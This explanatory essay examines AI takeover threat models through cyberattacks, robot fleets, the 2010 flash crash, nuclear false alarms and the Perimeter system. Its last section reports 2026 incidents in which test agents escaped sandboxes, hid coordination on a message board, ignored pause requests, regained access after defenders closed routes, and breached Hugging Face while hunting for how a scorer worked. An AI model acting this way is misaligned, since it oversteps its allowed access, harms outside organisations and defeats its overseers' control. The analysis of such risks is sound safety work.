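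The Record reports that the December attacks were formally attributed to Russia's Federal Security Service in July 2026, although CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the second plant. If the attribution is right, a well-funded intelligence service spent months on an operation that caused a short outage at one plant and ruined a lot of equipment. It might have achieved more with better luck or if employees had been less alert. Still, the Polish and Ukrainian cases both show that breaking into a control system is far from enough to keep control of the equipment it runs.

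### When people supply the planning

In all these attacks, people chose the targets and decided when to strike. This suggests a reply to Carlsmith, who thinks AI becomes dangerous on the largest scale when a system combines advanced capability with agentic planning and strategic awareness. The system may not need all three, because a person can supply the planning and strategic awareness while the machine supplies only the capability.

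The argument starts from the familiar thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips works out that it should convert everything, people included, into paperclips. Now remove the AI's ability to plan. It is superb at whatever task someone sets it, but it has no strategy and no picture of its own position in the world. Then add a person who wants power:

1. The person breaks a bid for power into steps that the system can carry out.
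2. At each critical point the person decides whether to act, hide or change course.
3. The person conceals the operation and runs more copies of the system as it succeeds.
4. The person ends up in control, perhaps with a few associates, and nobody else can reverse the result.

An intelligence agency might follow this route by using an AI that excelled at hacking and manipulation to enter foreign government networks and make other countries dependent on services that only the agency provides. For everyone outside the agency, the outcome could be as bad as defeat by an AI that had devised the plan itself. It might also come sooner, because AI systems may become extremely good at particular tasks well before they can plan reliably over years. People could supply the planning, since Carlsmith observes that people and institutions pursue long-term goals and that almost all people seek some kind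 of power in some circumstances.

This would be human misuse. As with the worms, any takeover would be by the people giving the instructions, not by the machine. The distinction means little to people who have lost their freedom, so governments have good reason to worry about both outcomes. They still differ, because a human ruler grows old, can be bribed or overthrown, and relies on the loyalty of other people, while machines that took over might have none of these weaknesses.

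A second objection is that the person and the machine together still meet Carlsmith's conditions of capability, planning and strategic awareness, so his account describes the danger correctly once it treats the pair as one agent. Defenders of the argument reply that dividing the work between a person and a machine makes practical differences. Police and courts can act against the person, and investigators may find traces of the instructions and results that the two have to exchange. One person can also direct only so many systems, a limit that doesn't apply to a machine that plans for itself.

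The last of these differences counts against the argument as much as for it. If human attention limits how many systems a conspirator can direct, it also limits how far the conspiracy can grow. The Stuxnet team needed detailed knowledge of one plant, and in Ukraine several people had to operate breakers themselves from a distance. A bid for lasting control over a whole society would require an enormous number of decisions, many of them at the same time. The more of these the conspirator leaves to the machine, the more planning the machine must do, so the case is no longer one of capability without planning.

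The argument also doesn't support the view that ordinary automation is enough. It drops two of Carlsmith's conditions but keeps advanced capability, and the intelligence agency it describes has an AI that performs complex tasks better than any human team. Stuxnet is a fair illustration of how people can direct a program that has no agency, but a much weaker one of catastrophe, since a great deal of human planning produced a delay of a few months.

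### Machines that share software

Stuxnet's makers worked out how to damage one plant. Machines that run the same software are a more efficient target because they share the same weaknesses.

In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a journalist who had agreed to the experiment was driving it on a motorway. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles that might have had the same weakness. An attacker who had found it first would have had a very large choice of targets. The company sent owners corrected software on a USB stick, so each repair depended on the owner or a dealer installing it.

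On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to its protective software, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The update crashed over a hundred times as many machines as Slammer infected, and nobody had to break in, because the owners had already given CrowdStrike access to their computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within two hours, but many of the affected computers crashed again each time they started and could not receive the correction over the network, so technicians repaired them one at a time.

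Protective software needs deep access to a computer to stop a hostile program, and software of the same general kind saved the large Polish heat and power plant. An organisation that refuses such software to avoid another CrowdStrike failure becomes easier to attack, so the usual advice to reduce connections is harder to follow than it sounds.

The CrowdStrike failure is probably the best single piece of evidence for how far an update channel can reach. It was accidental, though, and it left computers unable to start, so an attacker could not have used them. Somebody with control of the channel could have sent a working program and taken over 8.5 million computers in airlines, hospitals, shops and offices. One identical command would be enough to disable them all, but to use them to run anything, an attacker would have to know what each one is for and decide what it should do.

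### RAND's warning about robots

In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about shared software to machines that move, including self-driving cars, drones, and household and business robots. They note that millions are already in use. Their central claim is that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". An attacker who found a weakness common to many robots could give them all new instructions, which they would carry out in homes, streets and workplaces where people already trusted them. Vermeer and colleagues call this a robotic version of the insider threat, the security term for harm by someone who already has legitimate access.

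They sort the possible consequences by who is giving the instructions and how severe the harm is:

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Isolated assaults | One attack with many casualties | None listed |
| Organised groups | Stalking and threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several attacks with many casualties |
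| Hostile states | Stalking and threats against leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |

Most of the paper is about human misuse. People are in charge in every row of the table, and machines that act for themselves appear only in the surrounding text. There, Vermeer and colleagues mention that a "rogue AGI agent" or a misaligned system might do what a hostile state could. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for human-level AI.

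Their most detailed example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues expect that the country would afterwards have to find the failures that made the attack possible, repair the damage and rebuild trust in robots. This would be a disaster, but not a takeover. They say the risk may extend to all of humanity, but they do not describe how a robot attack would lead to permanent control over people.

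#### How they would make robots safer

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards as a pyramid. The base is safe design. A robot should fail gradually when something breaks, then go somewhere it can wait without hurting anyone. People should monitor the critical points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against hackers and people who physically tamper with the robot. The top layer is laws and incentives, including manufacturer liability, compulsory standards, and bans on the riskiest combinations of features.

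One principle common to the layers is to give a robot only the abilities its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, so a machine that never needs to grip anything should not have hands. They list rules that regulators might adopt on the same principle, such as limiting a care robot's grip strength, keeping AGI out of the software that controls mobile robots, or allowing updates only while a robot is at an authorised charging station with a cable attached. The last rule would not stop a faulty update from reaching a whole fleet, but the robots would be stationary when they received it.

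Some of the proposals conflict. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources, but also requiring an encrypted wireless channel through which people can direct a robot away from danger. People need such a channel to take back control, but attackers could use it too, so it needs to be secured as carefully as a channel open to everybody. Attackers reached the second Polish plant through a private mobile network that the grid operator used for its remote equipment, where a configuration error let devices communicate with each other. CERT Polska found that the same configuration was common in Poland.

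Vermeer and colleagues find few restrictions, if any, that a government could impose on robots without some economic loss, because the features that make a robot dangerous in the wrong hands (mobility, dexterity and the ability to do many different jobs) also make it worth buying. They also acknowledge that inspectors enforcing their rules would struggle to check so many machines.

#### Why the worst cases need AGI

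The phrase "a software update away" suggests an infrastructure-based threat model, in which the robots are already in place and need only new instructions. The worst cases in the paper also depend on AGI. Vermeer and colleagues describe robots with high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an AGI. They expect the AGI to help attackers break into many systems and then to carry out instructions with "intelligent autonomy". The update would therefore have to contain human-level AI, which they say might arrive before 2030 or much later.

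A takeover seems to require advanced AI once people start to respond. Suppose an attacker took over a million robots of many kinds with only ordinary software. A single command could send vehicles off the road or stop all the robots, much as the CrowdStrike update stopped computers, and the harm might be very serious. But if people then blocked streets, switched off charging stations or cut the mobile network, the robots would need new plans suited to each place, and the attacker could not write a million of them. The robots or a central system would have to make those plans, which takes general planning ability, though perhaps not superintelligence.

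Today's robots also lack the bodies for a takeover. The kinds that exist in large numbers mostly do one job. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a room but cannot open the door, a delivery drone can crash into something but cannot repair a power line, and a driverless car cannot use a tool. Humanoid robots come closer to a general worker, but in September 2025 Vermeer and colleagues described the market for them as nascent and wrote that many problems had to be solved before general AI models for robots would be practical. They cite a forecast by the market research firm ABI Research of 2.8 million mobile robot shipments by 2030. The danger depends on what those machines can do as well as how many there are. New software can improve a robot's skill with the parts it has, but it cannot add hands or a larger battery. Whether machines could keep each other supplied and repaired is an even harder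 question.

Vermeer and colleagues also write that trained people to repair and restore services might be scarce after an attack if robots had already taken over much of that work. This risk does not depend on AGI. In Ukraine and Poland such people were available, and they got the equipment running before anyone had explained the attack. A country that keeps fewer of them each year will take longer to recover from the same attack, even if the attackers' software has not improved.

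## Automatic systems that act faster than people: the 2010 market crash and nuclear warning

The engineers who restored power in Ukraine had time to travel to the substations, but some automatic systems finish acting before anyone could reach them or even work out what is happening. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought speed alone could put a machine beyond human control. Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that a machine no more intelligent than people may still do its work before they understand it.

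### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener thought that people can probably understand any machine they build sooner or later, but that they might do so too late to intervene. By the time a driver sees a wall and reacts, for example, the car may already have hit it. He was answering the common claim that people can always interfere with a machine or change its instructions, because it contains only what they put into it.

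To control a machine, he argued, people need a way to stop it and information about when to do so. He compared lacking that information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but the patient cannot sense where the limbs are and falls over. With a fast machine, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his industrial example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months late that he should have stopped production. Even a process that takes months to cause harm can be dangerous if it runs faster than news of its results reaches someone who can act on it.

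Wiener also claimed that machines can be original, citing an IBM checkers program as evidence. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. It adjusted the weights after comparing games it had won with those it had lost or drawn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who had programmed it.

That man was Arthur Samuel, who published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people have put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

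Wiener and Samuel agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In an unpublished 1949 draft for the New York Times, quoted in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, Wiener warned that machines will do what people ask and "not what we ought to ask them to do". Samuel could have accepted that warning, since Wiener assumed that people set the machines' aims.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed about originality, but their dispute was mostly over the words "put in". Samuel emphasised the learning procedure, which he had written, while Wiener emphasised the tactics it produced, which Samuel had not foreseen.

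The important disagreement is about control. Samuel concluded that the danger lies with people because a machine's aims come from them. Two decades later, in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and complained that his followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". This is a fair point about blame, but Samuel's argument about intentions does not rule out a loss of control, because a person can write every instruction in a program and still be unable to stop it in time.

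Samuel's point counts against a takeover, because a machine that only follows instructions has no reason to hold on to power unless someone has told it to. His point is much less reassuring about accidents, and half a century later the 2010 stock market crash provided a good test of Wiener's side of the argument.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged for several minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length and adds a study of trading records from that day and the three days before.

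The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Traders use it to bet on the stock market or protect themselves against a fall. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, when prices were already unusually volatile, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to offset the risk on shares it owned.

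The program's one rule was to target sales equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,700 a minute, which implies a market volume of some 30,000 a minute. If panic doubled that volume, the rule would double the program's sales to 5,400 a minute. The fund presumably chose this rule to avoid swamping the market, since high volume usually means there are plenty of buyers.

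That afternoon, high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and resell within seconds, bought the first contracts and sold many of them to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. These trades weren't passing the contracts to anyone who wanted to keep them, yet each one added to the volume that governed the selling program.

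Other programs spread the fall to the stock market. Traders who exploit price differences between markets bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which pushed stock prices down too.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the firms acting as middlemen never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, a small fraction of what the fund was trying to sell. They also found that the high-frequency traders, the most active programs in the market, traded during the crash roughly as they had on the quiet days before it, while the slower middlemen changed their pattern of trading. Nobody had designed any of these programs to cause a crash. By 2:45:28 the orders to buy E-minis had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day.

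People still disagree about how much the big sale contributed to the crash. The trade press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager. In a statement carried in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily, and that the E-mini had risen during its sale. The company had a reputation to protect, but the program did keep selling while prices recovered, so the sale cannot be the whole explanation. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit" and also pointed to bad economic news from Europe. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year.

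### The five-second pause

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a rule called Stop Logic. Many investors leave standing instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. Under Stop Logic, the exchange's system suspends trading when it detects that a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points.

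During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade goes through. The exchange then sets a new starting price by auction, as it does every morning. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to return with orders to buy. The company has an interest in saying so, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. But the fall ended at the pause almost to the second, so coincidence seems unlikely.

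Individual shares and funds traded elsewhere without the same pause, and some continued to fall after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. Some shares sold for a penny because certain firms that were required to quote prices had entered ones they never expected anyone to accept. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators extended automatic pauses to individual shares.

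Wiener's description fits this event well. The main disturbance lasted 36 minutes, and the official explanation took nearly five months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* gives 30 September as the release date of the full findings. Wiener was less clearly right that people can avoid disaster only if their understanding keeps up with the machine. The pause rule consisted of a number, a timer and an instruction to stop, and involved no understanding of the mutual fund, the high-frequency traders or the news from Europe.

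A simple five-second pause was enough for several reasons. Every E-mini trade passed through one exchange, which could halt them all, much as GitHub could block Shai-Hulud at the package registry. The pause itself did almost no harm, and none of the trading programs tried to get around it. The damage from the crash was also largely reversible, because prices can recover and exchanges can cancel trades, though some investors who sold near the bottom still lost money.

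A brake of this kind also has to be in place beforehand, at the right point and with the right threshold. Individual shares had no such brake that day. The problem did not disappear after 2010. Kirilenko and colleagues note a similar sudden swing in the market for American government bonds in October 2014.

### Three false alarms

Most of the conditions that made the market's brake work don't exist for nuclear weapons. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Nobody can recall it or reverse its effects. Any brake therefore has to work before launch, and during the Cold War that brake was largely people checking whether a warning was real.

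On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attack, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning computers. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and judged the alarm false after about six minutes. NORAD later built a separate test site so that exercises would not run on the live system.

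On 3 June 1980, displays again showed Soviet missiles, first two and then far more. The numbers kept changing and differed between command posts, but bomber crews still started their engines and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. NORAD officers found no sign of an attack in their sensor data and dismissed the warning within minutes. The cause was a failed computer chip that cost less than a dollar. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The same fault caused another alarm three days later.

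One of these alarms nearly reached the president. Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, writes in his memoirs that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Accounts differ on whether this happened in 1979 or 1980.

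Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system alerted a bunker south of Moscow to the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even, and that about 23 minutes passed before he could be sure nothing was coming. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flame of rocket engines.

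The common description of Petrov as the man who saved the world probably exaggerates his role. His job was to report what the system showed, and the leaders who would decide whether to launch would also have heard from the radar stations. But the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, relations with the United States were very bad, and a confident report of an attack would have left those leaders only minutes to decide.

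The American cases suggest that stopping a false alarm does not always require human judgement. Both times, a second source of information exposed the error, and a machine can compare two sources. An automatic rule that required satellites and radars to indicate an attack independently would not have raised an alarm in June 1980, or in 1983, since Soviet radars never detected a missile.

Such a rule might have failed in November 1979. The exercise data imitated a full attack, so a computer relying on the contaminated system might have received all the confirmation the rule required. The officers did better because they could bypass that system and ask the stations directly. A designer could give a machine the same ability, but only after foreseeing that the warning computer might be running an exercise. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles is an even clearer example of a judgment that nobody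 had written into the procedure.

Three alarms that ended well are also weak evidence that people are reliable, because if one had led to nuclear war, there might have been nobody left to record it.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union nevertheless built a partly automatic system for launching its missiles. Its name was Perimeter, and it went into service in 1985. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike might kill them before they could order retaliation. The best-known history is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. On this account the system would work roughly as follows:

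1. In a crisis, the leadership switches it on.
2. Sensors look for signs that nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory.
3. The system checks whether its links to the military high command still work.
4. If it detects explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they go ahead, special rockets fly across the country and send the launch order by radio to the surviving missiles.

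The United States also had rockets for broadcasting launch orders until 1991, but only Perimeter used a machine to determine when launch authority should pass to the bunker.

In Hoffman's account, Soviet planners considered a version with no people in the bunker, and the leadership rejected it. The evidence is mostly interviews with former officers and designers, who disagree. Some described a system that could send the order entirely by itself. It is also unclear how much choice the duty officers would have had, since they would have been underground with no contact with their superiors and presumably under instructions to launch when the conditions were met. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but outsiders cannot check its present state or how it has changed.

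Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning has a strong reason to launch before the missiles arrive. If he knows that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can switch the system on and wait. The three false alarms give this argument some support, because no weapon exploded in any of them and Perimeter's conditions would not have been met. But the argument depends on the sensors and on the leader's confidence in them. A single accidental or terrorist explosion, combined with a communications failure, might look much like the start of a war.

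### Catastrophe without power

If the Soviet leadership had approved the fully automatic version and it had fired by mistake, hundreds of millions of people might have died. The machine would have been little more intelligent than a thermostat, comparing some readings with fixed limits and sending a signal.

This is the strongest example so far for people who think the danger lies in infrastructure. It also exposes a gap in Carlsmith's argument that people would probably contain a passive failure before it reached the largest scale. A launch system already has enough power to cause a catastrophe, so a failure does not need to grow first, and people get no chance to notice it while it is small.

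But the machine would not have taken over. It would not have wanted power or gained any beyond what its makers had given it, and it would have had none left once the missiles had launched. RAND's researchers consider human extinction unlikely even after a full nuclear war. Any survivors would have had to rebuild in terrible conditions, but no machine would have ruled them.

A machine that is allowed to decide whether to start a nuclear war controls a decision that matters to humanity for as long as the arrangement lasts, so someone might call the handover itself a takeover. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's worry about delegated authority applies directly to this arrangement. In peacetime, though, officers can disconnect a launch system, and this one would do nothing to stop them. Its control becomes lasting only if people no longer dare to disconnect it, for example because each country fears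 that its rival will keep its own.

Nuclear weapons could also help a machine take power through blackmail, but this would require far more intelligence. A blackmailer has to make a threat that people believe, work out what they are likely to concede, notice when they are secretly preparing to resist, and above all refrain from firing, since firing destroys much of what it wants to control. A device that launches whenever its conditions are met cannot bargain. Bargaining would require something close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness.

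Wiener warned that engineers might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring rules differed from the country's goals, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival. It would be more sophisticated than Perimeter and might surprise its makers, but it would not need a desire for power to be dangerous.

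### What governments have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a conference reviewing the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement. An American defence law passed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for a positive human action to carry out a president's order to use nuclear weapons. A year later the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, without the support of the United States or Russia.

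The 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the 2022 statement also covers the actions that inform it, including warning. This difference is important because a government could fully comply with the 2024 agreement while a machine prepared everything that the president saw. In 1979, the false picture on the commanders' screens was dangerous even though they kept full authority over launch.

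These promises also concern secret software, and no government lets a rival inspect its nuclear command system. They probably do some good by making it harder for officials to propose full automation, but another country has little reason to rely on them in a crisis.

Recent analysis covers more than who decides to launch nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, warns that AI may shorten the time to respond and make failures harder to address. It also lists automation bias, the tendency to trust what a machine reports, among the risks that remain even if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the work, but neither concern depends on machines that seek power.

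An officer who has less time will rely more on the machine's summary. If AI combines the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officer may also lose the separate sources that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980. AI could also help by spotting a faulty sensor or an implausible pattern faster than a tired crew. Which effect is larger probably depends on how armed forces design the system and train the people who use it.

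For systems connected with nuclear weapons, the Federation of American Scientists recommends stricter approval for riskier uses, independent review, records that auditors can examine, and tests of how people behave when they work with the machine. Such tests deserve more attention than they usually get. One useful test would recreate the accident of November 1979 by feeding a convincing simulated attack to an isolated copy of the warning centre and checking whether the officers still telephone the radar stations.

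## AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at two American companies broke into the computers of organisations that nobody had told them to attack, and some of them found new routes after people had closed the old ones. By contrast, the Slammer worm could not infect a patched machine, and the Shai-Hulud worm changed only when people rewrote it. The agents were far more capable than these worms but far less capable than a superintelligence, so their break-ins are useful evidence of what intelligence adds to access.

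### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the benchmark it used, ExploitGym, each agent (a separate copy of a model) must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, without open internet access. But the agents could install software through a package service on OpenAI's own network, which was connected to the internet.

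Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among these 198.

The trouble had begun weeks earlier, during training, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package service on 12 May asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and left their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team saw an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the board again, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July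 the service failed because the agents were using it so heavily. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

Within about a day of the restart, agents had a new route to the internet and a new message board. The most detailed account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models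 and datasets.

On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face logins that people had left exposed on the public internet, and posted them on the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others had left their own tasks to help. Less than 13 hours after the first command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an unrelated process shut them down. The remaining agents copied private source code before Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

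Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the detection to a monitoring system that uses a language model to separate serious signals from routine ones. The company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It then used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the analysis because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company ran an openly available model on its own computers.

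At that point neither company knew where the attack had come from. On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the ExploitGym tests, and on 20 July they found credentials that matched those stolen from Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. After testing resumed, the agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days before OpenAI began to stop them.

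### What the agents were after

Accounts of the agents' motive differ. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on a test. It says the agents had inferred that the company might host the solutions. OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were instead looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked.

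Their account makes the attack on Hugging Face much stranger, because the attack did nothing for the agents' scores. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit it, because the published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have had full marks immediately.

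Wijk and colleagues are probably closer to the truth, because they could read the agents' messages and the reasoning the models wrote before acting, while Hugging Face mostly saw what happened on its own servers. Their evidence also has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, agreed the questions with the investigators beforehand, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free computing from the company. Because there were about 1,300 very long transcripts, they left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and worry that the agents' summaries were too charitable.

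On either account, the aim was narrow and came from a test that people had set, but the means were much broader. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of what Carlsmith worries about, a planning system that acquires power as a means to some other objective. The power these agents acquired was over computers, though, and neither investigation found an attempt to use it against people. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

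### What the agents did that a worm could not

The agents were slower than Slammer, which had reached most of its victims in ten minutes, but they could choose their next step based on what they found. No one had given them a list of targets, and they turned to Hugging Face only after other approaches had failed.

The agents could also adapt. In early July, OpenAI closed the route that agents had used to gain control of the package service and limited the requests they could send through it. The agents then found a different weakness. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, which summarises the victim's forensic account, describes how the agent regained access whenever defenders closed a path. Shai-Hulud, by contrast, needed people to adapt it. The agents sometimes failed to adapt. When Hugging Face revoked their credentials on 13 July, some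 of the remaining agents mistook the failure for a temporary fault and waited for the service to come back.

The agents' cooperation was the biggest surprise. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. The agents that received them often passed parts on to others. Some agents took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the result would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several results that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone.

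The agents were poorly coordinated. They got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and a few refused to take part, calling the attack unethical. But of the 533 agents that were active during the attack and had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. One agent had stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone in charge had approved.

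J. Hellenthal, the network operator who proposed to start worrying when a program rewrites itself and adds its own features, might count this as a partial case. The agents wrote new tools and shared them, but they did not alter the model they ran on. OpenAI's training altered the model, and it seems to have made the problem worse. In a review after the incident, the company found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

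### Break-ins at Anthropic and tests in Britain

OpenAI's disclosure led a competitor, Anthropic, to search its own records. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have obtained internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into real systems without anyone noticing at the time. The break-ins affected three organisations, and four of the six runs affected the same one, according to SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*.

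Anthropic's models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, and their instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left the environment online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so the models could reach real systems without having to escape. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, created much of their dangerous access from a link that people had meant to be narrow. They also often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was a real company outside the scope of their task, but carried on.

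Anthropic counted successful intrusions into outside organisations in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This is some evidence that the possibility of access rarely leads to a break-in by itself, though many of those runs may never have had a working connection. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. This rate is much higher, but the two are not comparable because the institute was counting a milder problem.

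Companies may have missed other incidents. Anthropic found its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and it has encouraged other laboratories to do similar reviews.

### A fixed network and better models

In the real incidents, capability and access changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A UK AI Security Institute test holds access constant by giving each model the same simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a later version did so in 6 of 10.

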